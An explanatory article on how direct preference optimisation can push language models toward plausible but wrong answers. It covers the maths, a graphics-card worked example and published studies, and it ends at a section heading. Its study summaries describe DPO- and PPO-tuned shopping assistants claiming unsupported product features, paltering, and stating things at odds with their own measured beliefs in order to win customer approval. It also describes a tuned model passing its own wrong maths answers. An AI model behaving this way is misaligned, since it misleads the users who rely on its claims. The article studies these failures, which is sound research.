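# Why direct preference optimisation (DPO) can favour plausible but technically wrong answers

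## How DPO works, and three meanings of "the model prefers"

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model after its main training, using pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, a person or another AI system has marked one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the most successful method for fitting a language model to human preferences.

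A model tuned with DPO can state falsehoods that sound right, for several possible reasons. The raters may have preferred the wrong answer. A bare comparison between two answers may contain too little information to separate truth from good presentation. The DPO formula may respond to wording, leave the model's existing errors uncorrected, or shift probability towards answers that nobody rated. Telling these explanations apart takes a little mathematics.

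Rafailov and colleagues mention a closely related problem in their introduction. A developer might want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but would not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. The paper presents preference training as the way to select good behaviour from everything a model has learned. That works only if the people who supply the preferences do not share the misconception.

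### Probabilities, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Every complete answer therefore has a probability as well, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

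$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position, and $\pi$ the model. The probability of an answer gets small quickly as tokens are added. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 1 in 87. Comparing two answers by their odds, the probability of one divided by the probability of the other, is therefore often more useful.

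The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it in the same way on a much smaller set of prompts with good responses. The model learns to imitate those responses, but SFT has no direct way to mark one answer as worse than another.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Such pairs are attractive partly because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

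### A question about two graphics cards

One factual question with a tempting wrong answer is which graphics card has more raw memory bandwidth, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060 Ti or its successor, the RTX 4060 Ti. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass between a card's memory chips and its processor each second. The original 3060 Ti, released in December 2020 with GDDR6 memory, has about 448 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The 4060 Ti, released in May 2023, has about 288 GB/s, so the older card has over 50% more.

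The figures follow from two specifications. Multiply the width of the memory connection in bits by the speed of each line in gigabits per second, then divide by eight to get bytes. For the 3060 Ti that is 256 × 14 / 8 = 448, and for the 4060 Ti it is 128 × 18 / 8 = 288. The newer card does have faster memory chips, but Nvidia halved the width of the connection. (A later version of the 3060 Ti with GDDR6X memory reaches 608 GB/s, which only widens the gap.)

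Nvidia has also published a figure that seems to contradict this. Burnes (2023), in *A Deeper Look At VRAM On GeForce RTX 40 Series Graphics Cards*, an article on the company's site, describes the 4060 Ti's 32-megabyte cache, a small store of fast memory close to the processor. The card does not need to fetch data from the memory chips if it is already in the cache. In Nvidia's tests, the large cache cut memory traffic by just over half compared with a 2-megabyte one. Burnes concludes from this that a card of the new design with 288 GB/s of bandwidth would perform like one of the older design with 554 GB/s. The 554 GB/s is an "effective" figure that describes performance. The question is about raw bandwidth, which is still 288 GB/s.

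The wrong answer is easy to believe because the 4060 Ti is newer and Burnes describes it as faster than the 3060 Ti overall. Someone who knows that newer cards tend to beat older ones, and doesn't look up the specification, will pick the 4060 Ti.

In an invented preference pair for this question, the chosen answer is "The RTX 4060 Ti has more raw memory bandwidth." The rejected answer is the same sentence with "3060" in place of "4060". Answers in real pairs are usually much longer and differ in many ways at once, but changing only the card's name keeps the arithmetic simple.

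### RLHF and the Bradley-Terry model

RLHF, the method that DPO was designed to simplify, usually has three phases. Developers first run SFT. Next, they have the SFT model produce pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and use those choices to train an explicit reward model, a separate network that scores an answer to a given prompt. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to tune the language model to produce answers that score highly.

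To get from choices to scores, the second phase needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r^*$ and that the chance of a rater picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

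The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

This score is whatever number reproduces the raters' choices, whether or not those choices are correct. If 70% of raters pick the 4060 Ti, which is the wrong answer, then under Bradley-Terry it scores higher than the right answer by $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. An explicit reward model that learned this pair perfectly would score the false sentence above the true one by the same amount.

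Training the explicit reward model $r_\phi$ means minimising the loss $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r))$, averaged over the pairs. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

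The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the model from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

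This phase is awkward because generating text means picking discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate the objective directly and optimise it by gradient descent. They usually use a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has to sample fresh answers throughout training.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found that the sampling is avoidable, because the objective has an exact solution on paper. The steps are short.

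The KL penalty is itself an average, the expected value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. Put that into the objective, divide by β and flip the sign. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{w(y)}\right]$$

where $w(y)$ stands for $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This looks almost like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $w$. The only obstacle is that $w$ does not sum to 1 over all answers, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, fixes that, and changes the objective only by a constant, $\log Z(x)$, that does not depend on $\pi$. What remains is a true KL divergence. It reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is

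$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Lambert describes this as the reference model "reweighted by reward".

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it runs over every possible answer. So the solution is not much use as it stands. The trick in DPO is to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

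$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which an answer's probability has changed. Then

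$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(y_1)-\beta\log\rho^*(y_2)\big)$$

The separate reward model has dropped out. The probability of a rater's choice now depends on two language models and nothing else. All that is left is to replace the ideal $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss:

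$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_c)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the same ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$.

The quantity $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. Computing the loss for a pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the chosen and rejected answers under both the tuned model and the reference model. Lambert shows that the core of this computation fits in a few lines of code.

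DPO has the same target as RLHF, so with perfect optimisation a mistake by the raters would distort both methods equally. DPO's derivation also assumes that the reference model itself produced the answer pairs, but developers often reuse public datasets instead. Rafailov and colleagues suggest partly correcting for this by first fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference model.

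### What each training step does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the loss fastest, and steps the opposite way. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_r)-\hat r(y_c)\big)\big(g(y_c)-g(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

with $\hat r$ for the implicit reward and $g(y)$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that raises the probability of answer $y$ fastest. The bracket on the right pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's probability down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the implicit reward puts the rejected answer far ahead, and shrinks towards 0 once the chosen answer has a comfortable lead, so training spends its effort on pairs it still has in the wrong order. In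 the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

At the first step the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of exactly one half, regardless of the probabilities the model initially assigned to the two answers. The expression has no term for whether an answer is true. Swapping the labels on the graphics-card pair would reverse the direction of the first update without changing its size.

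### Three things "prefers the wrong answer" can mean

People say that DPO "prefers" a wrong answer in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The label may favour the wrong answer. The preference is then in the data, because a rater or an AI judge marked that answer as chosen before any training took place. This is easy to overlook when "preferred" is loosely described as "correct". *Direct preference optimization*, OpenAI's customer documentation, tells customers to supply "a correct and incorrect example response", although the method takes a preferred and a non-preferred one. In its sample pair, about the weather in San Francisco, the preferred answer gives a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F, while the non-preferred answer says only that it is not particularly cold. The sample's list of tools is empty, so a model that learned to answer in the preferred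 way would have no source for the temperatures.

The implicit reward may be higher for the wrong answer than for the right one, meaning that training has raised the wrong answer's probability by a larger factor. Researchers summarise these comparisons as reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward.

"The model prefers an answer" can also mean that the tuned model is more likely to output it than the alternative. This is the sense that matters to a user, who never sees a reward. It is measured by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) stress the difference between this sense and the reward-based one. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because people read text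 generated by the tuned model, not by its ratio to the reference model.

The answer with the higher implicit reward isn't always the one the model is more likely to give, because the reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model, while the output depends on the final probabilities. Suppose the reference model favours the right card by 8 to 1, and DPO training on the mislabelled pair reduces this to 2 to 1. The odds have moved towards the wrong card by a factor of 4, so with β at 0.1, the wrong answer's implicit reward is higher than the right answer's by $0.1\times\log 4\approx 0.14$. The model now prefers the wrong card as measured by the implicit reward, but it still gives the right one twice as often.

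The reverse case is more troubling. The label is now correct, but the reference model starts out 8 to 1 in favour of the wrong card.

| Chosen answer | Odds before DPO | Odds after DPO | Implicit reward favours | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4060 Ti (wrong) | 8 to 1 for the 3060 Ti | 2 to 1 for the 3060 Ti | 4060 Ti | 3060 Ti |
| 3060 Ti (right) | 8 to 1 for the 4060 Ti | 2 to 1 for the 4060 Ti | 3060 Ti | 4060 Ti |

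A developer who tracks only reward accuracy would count both pairs as learned. In the lower row, the data and the implicit reward both favour the correct answer, but the model still gives the wrong one most of the time. Even ranking accuracy compares only two particular answers, and the tuned model may produce neither.

### Where perfect training would end

How far would DPO move the odds if training went on until the loss could fall no further? Suppose many raters see the graphics-card pair and a share α of them pick the 4060 Ti. Write $u$ for the lead of the 4060 Ti in implicit reward. The average loss on the pair is then

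$$-\alpha\log\sigma(u)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-u)$$

and it is lowest when $\sigma(u)=\alpha$, that is, when the predicted share of raters equals the real one. This means $u=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. But $u$ is also β times the change in the log-odds between the two answers. Setting the two equal and solving for the new odds gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{4060 Ti})}{\pi^*(\text{3060 Ti})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{4060 Ti})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{3060 Ti})}\times\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

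Chen and colleagues prove this result for perfect optimisation of either the DPO or the RLHF objective. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the data contains those choices in their true proportions.

The factor is large mainly because of the exponent. With α at 0.7 and β at 0.1, the factor is $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. A model that starts at 8 to 1 for the right card would end at about 600 to 1 against it. The table shows how strongly the final odds depend on β, given the same starting odds.

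| β | Factor towards the wrong card when 70% of raters pick it | Resulting odds | Share of raters that would be enough to overturn 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 600 to 1 for the wrong card | just over 55% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 1.5 to 1 for the right card | 74% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.4 to 1 for the right card | 89% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5.2 to 1 for the right card | over 98% |

All four β values are realistic, at least in the sense that OpenAI let customers choose any value between 0 and 2. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, calls a value around 1 a sensible starting point but uses 0.1 in its worked example. At 0.1, a slim majority of mistaken raters is enough to make a model that was fairly confident in the correct answer favour the wrong one.

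If the reference model favours neither answer and β is 1, perfect training on raters who are wrong 70% of the time produces a model that also picks the wrong card 70% of the time, counting only these two answers. At β = 0.1, the same raters produce a model that is wrong nearly always, because a small β amplifies the majority's preference.

Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of datasets either have a single rater per pair or publish only the aggregated result, so they don't record how the votes split. If the 70% majority for the 4060 Ti enters the data as one label, it looks the same as a unanimous vote, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the lead grows, with no finite optimum.

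This account assumes perfect optimisation, which real training does not come close to. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking accuracy of released models was 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect optimisation would typically give them. The formula gives the direction of the training pressure and how β scales it, but does not predict what a particular model will do.

### Where DPO is in use

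DPO came out in May 2023, and by Lambert's account people took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made it work. It now has a supporting role, mostly as one of several training stages.

The open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RLVR as RLHF with a fixed, rule-based checker in place of the learned reward model. A maths answer, for instance, earns its reward by matching the known solution. Other developers arrange the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 8B has its DPO stage after reinforcement learning. The report on *Thomson* (2026) describes two rounds of DPO, with no separate SFT stage before them, as a much cheaper way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) has a single pass of DPO, in a variant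 that averages the implicit reward over an answer's length, right after the small model has learned from a larger one.

The labels in these pipelines often don't come from humans. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the roughly 260,000 pairs behind Olmo 3. In 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. A GPT model acting as a judge labelled another 125,000. In the Qwen pairs, the label depends only on which model wrote the answer, regardless of what the answer says. The larger model will usually answer questions about graphics cards more accurately, but when it is wrong and the smaller model is right, the label favours the wrong answer.

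Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources to use methods that can do better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result. The reason it gives is that preference tuning "shapes taste well and correctness poorly". In 2025, OpenAI similarly advised its customers to use DPO for tone, politeness and style, and reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks with measurable feedback.

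That commercial route is closing. Customers could tune three models of the GPT-4.1 family with DPO through OpenAI, and Microsoft made the same option available to its own customers in June 2025 (AliciaFrame, 2025, *June Fine-Tuning Updates*). According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The closure covers all of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, including supervised and reinforcement methods, so it is little evidence about DPO in particular.

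## Cases in which preference tuning made answers less accurate

No published study seems to document a DPO-tuned model ranking graphics cards or any other hardware in the wrong order, so the graphics-card question is an illustration. The nearest recorded cases come from a simulated shop, where DPO-tuned assistants said televisions had features that the product data did not support. Most of the other evidence comes from studies of biographies and school maths.

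A tuned model can be less accurate because it makes new false claims, becomes more confident in errors it already made, or leaves out a known fact that the reader needs.

### Shopping assistants

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop with ten kinds of product, including televisions, laptops and smartphones. In each scenario, the assistant's prompt listed the price and eight features of each of three products. A laptop's features included processor generation, memory and battery life. Each feature had a good value, a bad value or the note "not specified". The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could see at most the prices.

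Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It compared conversations with two shops' assistants and chose the more satisfactory service. Under "immediate feedback", it chose before it was told whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training pairs this way. To check the model's choices, they showed each of ten scenarios to 30 people, and the majority agreed with the model in every scenario. They then tuned two assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using DPO in some runs and PPO, a reinforcement learning method, in others.

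In one conversation with the DPO-tuned Llama-2-7B, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two sets had 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438. The third cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. The assistant said the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant also contradicted its prompt by saying that this set could play 3D films and that the $1,438 set had HDR (high dynamic range). The DPO-tuned Llama-3-8B made a similar mistake, telling a customer that all three televisions could play 3D films when the data confirmed this for only two.

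To compare satisfaction with actual benefit, Liang and colleagues put both on a scale from −1 to 1. The benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price that would have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Method | When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
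|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before learning the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| PPO | Before learning the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| DPO | After seeing a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After seeing a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.51 means that at least 51% of the DPO assistant's customers bought something that failed their requirement. For PPO the figure is at least 71%. With both methods, satisfaction rose during training on immediate feedback while the benefit fell. PPO did significantly more harm than DPO, which is some evidence that DPO's formula did not cause this failure. The bottom half of the table adds to that evidence, because the same DPO algorithm produced a positive benefit when the customer saw an outcome before choosing.

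Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real people. They gave half of their 200 participants a Llama-3-8B assistant tuned by DPO with immediate feedback, and the other half one tuned by DPO with simulated outcomes. Straight after the conversation, the two groups were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once participants knew whether the product met their requirement, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on participants' decisions to keep or return the product, was 64% in the first group and 23% in the second. No group used an untuned assistant, so the experiment isolates the effect of the feedback, not of DPO itself.

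The main failure here is new false claims. Unlike the shopping assistant in the graphics-card case, which had the specification in its prompt, a model answering from memory may not have learned the right figure.

Showing outcomes to the simulated customer did not eliminate false claims. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The DPO assistant trained with simulated outcomes presented a $950 machine as the only suitable one and left out a $770 machine that also had adjustable racks. Omitting this known fact made its claim about the $950 machine false. Liang and colleagues attribute such failures to the limited feedback, which covers the product the customer bought but not the alternatives.

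Tuning on immediate feedback also seems to have done harm outside the shop. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can spot hallucinations, it lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 57% to 50% for question answering and from 58% to 51% for summaries. *RLHS* labels the tuned model only "RLHF", its term for immediate feedback with either algorithm, so we can't tell whether DPO caused these drops.

### What the assistants claimed and what they "believed"

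In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether tuning damaged the assistants' understanding of the product data or only what they said about it. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

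| Information in the prompt | Llama-3-8B before tuning | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before tuning | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

When the information was missing, the untuned Llama-3-8B expressed uncertainty 62.3% of the time. After tuning it did so 9.7% of the time.

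The experimenters also asked each model directly whether the product had the feature, and treated the probability of a "yes" as the model's belief. Tuning changed these beliefs much less than it changed the claims. They measured the gap with the Bullshit Index, which is one minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim. It is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated, and tuning raised it by 0.285. This suggests that the models still had much of the right information but had become, in the paper's words, "uncommitted to reporting it".

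The measure of belief is rough. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The question also allowed only "yes" or "no", which is a poor fit for a feature the prompt left unspecified.

A bigger problem is that *Machine Bullshit* doesn't specify which algorithm was used to train the tuned models it tested. They came from the earlier shop experiments, which used both PPO and DPO. The table is therefore strong evidence about tuning on immediate satisfaction, but not about DPO specifically.

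Omission occurs here too, as paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. One customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Before tuning, Llama-3-8B named the two machines that had the filter and identified the cheaper one, at $302. After tuning, it recommended a $268 machine with an unspecified filter that "may meet" the requirement. It mentioned the $302 machine as another good option but did not say that this machine definitely had the filter.

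An AI judge found that paltering rose by 57.8% after tuning, about as much as unverified claims (55.6%). The drop in customer benefit associated with a paltering answer also grew, from 0.49 to 0.89, while the drop for an unverified claim stayed roughly the same. These classifications are less reliable than the counts in the table, because human raters agreed only slightly on which answers contained paltering.

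### Longer biographies with more errors

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied facts that a model has to recall from memory. Llama-2 70B was trained with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and then with DPO. The SFT model wrote the answers for the preference pairs and also judged how well they followed the instruction. The labels therefore rewarded helpfulness, with no separate check on the facts.

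Lin and colleagues asked each version of the model for biographies of 183 people and scored the biographies with FActScore. This automated measure splits an answer into small factual statements, checks each against reference text and reports the percentage that are correct.

| Version of Llama-2 70B | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five example biographies in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
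| After SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After SFT and standard DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |

DPO made the biographies 22% longer. The number of correct facts rose by 17%, but the number of errors rose by 31%. Each biography gained a net total of about 12 facts, of which only about 30% were correct, well below the accuracy of the shorter version. DPO therefore produced new false claims, mostly by getting the model to say more. On a general test of instruction following, an AI judge still preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 72.9% of the time.

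Extra length reduced accuracy most when the model had little information about the subject. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the SFT model gave a fairly short answer, while the DPO model wrote a detailed one with many errors. For the better-known actor Ji Sung, every version of the model wrote a detailed and mostly correct biography.

Most of the loss in the table came before DPO. SFT lowered the score by 8.4 points, and DPO lowered it by a further 2.4. A developer who compared only the pretrained model with the finished one could wrongly blame DPO for the whole decline.

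DPO can make answers longer and still raise the share of facts that are correct. On 241 factual instructions from a general test set, it lengthened the answers by 64% and raised the FActScore from 38.6 to 41.6. Errors per answer increased from 29.0 to 34.6, but correct facts increased faster. On a third set of 141 instructions, the FActScore fell from 54.4 to 52.9, although the model added about seven correct facts per answer and only one error. When all the facts in this set are pooled, the correct share rises from 45% to 51%. The two measures move in opposite directions because FActScore averages over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one.

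### Ranking the pairs by factual accuracy

DPO can make a model less accurate even when the chosen answers are more accurate than the rejected ones. Lin and colleagues first tested such pairs on the smaller Llama-2 7B. Letting the pretrained model look up documents raised its FActScore on biographies from 39.1 to 55.4, so they used biographies written with documents as the chosen answers and biographies written without them as the rejected answers. After DPO on these pairs, the model's score when writing without documents fell from 35.7 to 23.5. Errors per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9, while the number of correct facts fell slightly.

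The chosen answers in this experiment were more accurate on average, yet the model became much less accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chosen biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned, so training on them made it more likely to produce unfamiliar information. When they instead took both answers from the unaided model and used FActScore to pick between them, the score rose from 37.9 to 41.6.

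They applied that idea to the 70B model. For each factual instruction, the model wrote four answers, and an automated checker looked up the claims in each. The answer with the highest share of correct facts became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. They dropped pairs in which one answer followed the instruction much better than the other.

| DPO pairs used after the same SFT | FActScore on biographies | Errors per biography | Win rate against standard DPO |
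|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only (standard DPO) | 42.3 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Factual accuracy only | 47.1 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Both | 44.9 | 30.3 | 51.7% |

DPO with factual pairs alone cut errors to below the SFT level and made the biographies slightly shorter, but it also made answers to general instructions less helpful. Using both kinds of pair avoided the drop in helpfulness but lost about half of the factual gain.

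The full FLAME method also changes the SFT stage, where the model learns from its own answers to factual instructions and from human answers to all others. FLAME was about as helpful as standard DPO, with a win rate of 51.2%, but its DPO stage still lowered the model's FActScore on biographies from 49.5 to 47.9 and raised errors from 19.5 to 28.5. FLAME did better than standard training largely because its model was already more accurate before DPO.

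### Better at maths, worse at catching its own errors

DPO can raise accuracy and still make the remaining errors harder to catch. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on pairs drawn from 2,000 school maths problems. They sampled several solutions to each problem, looking for a correct one to use as the chosen answer and a wrong one to use as the rejected answer. The labels depended on whether the final number was right, not on human preference.

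At test time, the model solved a problem, then checked its answer and gave a verdict of "pass" or "fail". After DPO, accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, but the share of wrong answers that the model flagged as wrong fell from 67.8% to 44.7%.

Nikazad and Ramanujan also trained a separate copy of the model on the checking task, with the correct verdict as the chosen answer. This copy flagged only 46.3% of the model's errors, and its accuracy barely changed, at 83.6%. It did wrongly reject fewer correct answers, 4.3% compared with 13.4% before training. Both forms of DPO made the model more inclined to approve an answer, whether or not it was right.

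The percentages rest on few problems. The original model and the one trained on solutions each attempted 350, and the one trained on checking attempted 250. Working back from the published rates gives these counts:

| Model | Wrong answers | Flagged as wrong | Passed as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 59 of 350 | 40 | 19 |
| DPO on solutions | 47 of 350 | 21 | 26 |
| DPO on checking | 41 of 250 | 19 | 22 |

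After DPO on solutions, the model made 12 fewer errors, but seven more errors than before got past its own check. For someone who relies on that check, the tuned model is slightly worse. By a rough significance test, chance alone would produce so large a change in the flagging rate about 1 time in 50, and so large a gain in accuracy about 1 time in 5, so the accuracy gain is less certain. DPO may have fixed the errors that were easiest to spot and left the subtle ones, which would lower the flagging rate without any change in confidence. That would not explain the drop in flagging after training on checking, where accuracy stayed about the same.

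This study shows that the models became more confident in their errors, but it does not show that they made more of them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a related pattern in openly documented models, including Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT and then DPO. With each training stage, the models put more probability on their most likely first token. The increase began with SFT and continued in models that went on from DPO to RLVR, which rewards answers that a program can check. Rising confidence is therefore not specific to DPO or to preference training.

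### Cases in which DPO helped or made no difference

Some of DPO's clearest successes involve errors that are easy to define. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that sometimes tried to call a tool, such as a search function, when none was available. Nvidia ran DPO for only 50 steps, with 128 examples in each. On one reasoning test, the share of answers with an invented tool call fell from 8.33% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.15% to 69.19%. On AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 80.88% to 84.58%. A program can detect this kind of hallucination without any facts about the world, but it would need the correct figure to detect a wrong memory bandwidth.

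Results for general knowledge are less consistent. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. The DPO version made more claims supported by the evidence than the SFT version, and it refused to answer more often. The later reinforcement learning stage further increased the share of supported claims. The DPO result is nearly the opposite of FLAME's, in which DPO made the model write more about people it had little information on.

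In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), DPO barely changed how accurately Olmo, Llama and Qwen models recalled facts for Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Reinforcement learning produced large and lasting gains in the same models on questions held back from training, so they had room to improve.

Broader comparisons also show that preference tuning does not reliably improve accuracy. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured trustworthiness in five areas, including truthfulness, and found that it often got worse after models were tuned on general human preferences. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO frequently raised the hallucination rate in experiments on seven models, for instance from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B.

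## Why human raters and AI judges choose wrong answers

In the shop and biography experiments, the DPO algorithm stayed the same, but the models' accuracy varied with the preference pairs. The labels are therefore a natural first place to look for the cause of wrong answers.

Raters may regularly choose false answers because they often can't check the claims in an answer, or don't take the time. Instead, they judge by surface features such as length, formatting and a confident tone, which false answers can also have.

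A small calculation shows what this argument needs. Suppose a rater compares a true answer with a false one. With probability $c$, the rater checks the claims and picks the true answer. Otherwise, the rater goes by surface features and picks the false answer with probability $s$. The false answer then wins with probability

$$\alpha=(1-c)\,s$$

This is the same α, the share of mistaken raters, that sets the final odds under perfect training. If one rater in five looks up the two graphics cards, the wrong card gets a majority only if more than 62.5% of the others pick it. Careless raters therefore produce a wrong majority only when surface features clearly favour the false answer. If those features favoured neither answer, $s$ would be one half and the true answer would still win most votes.

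### How much raters check

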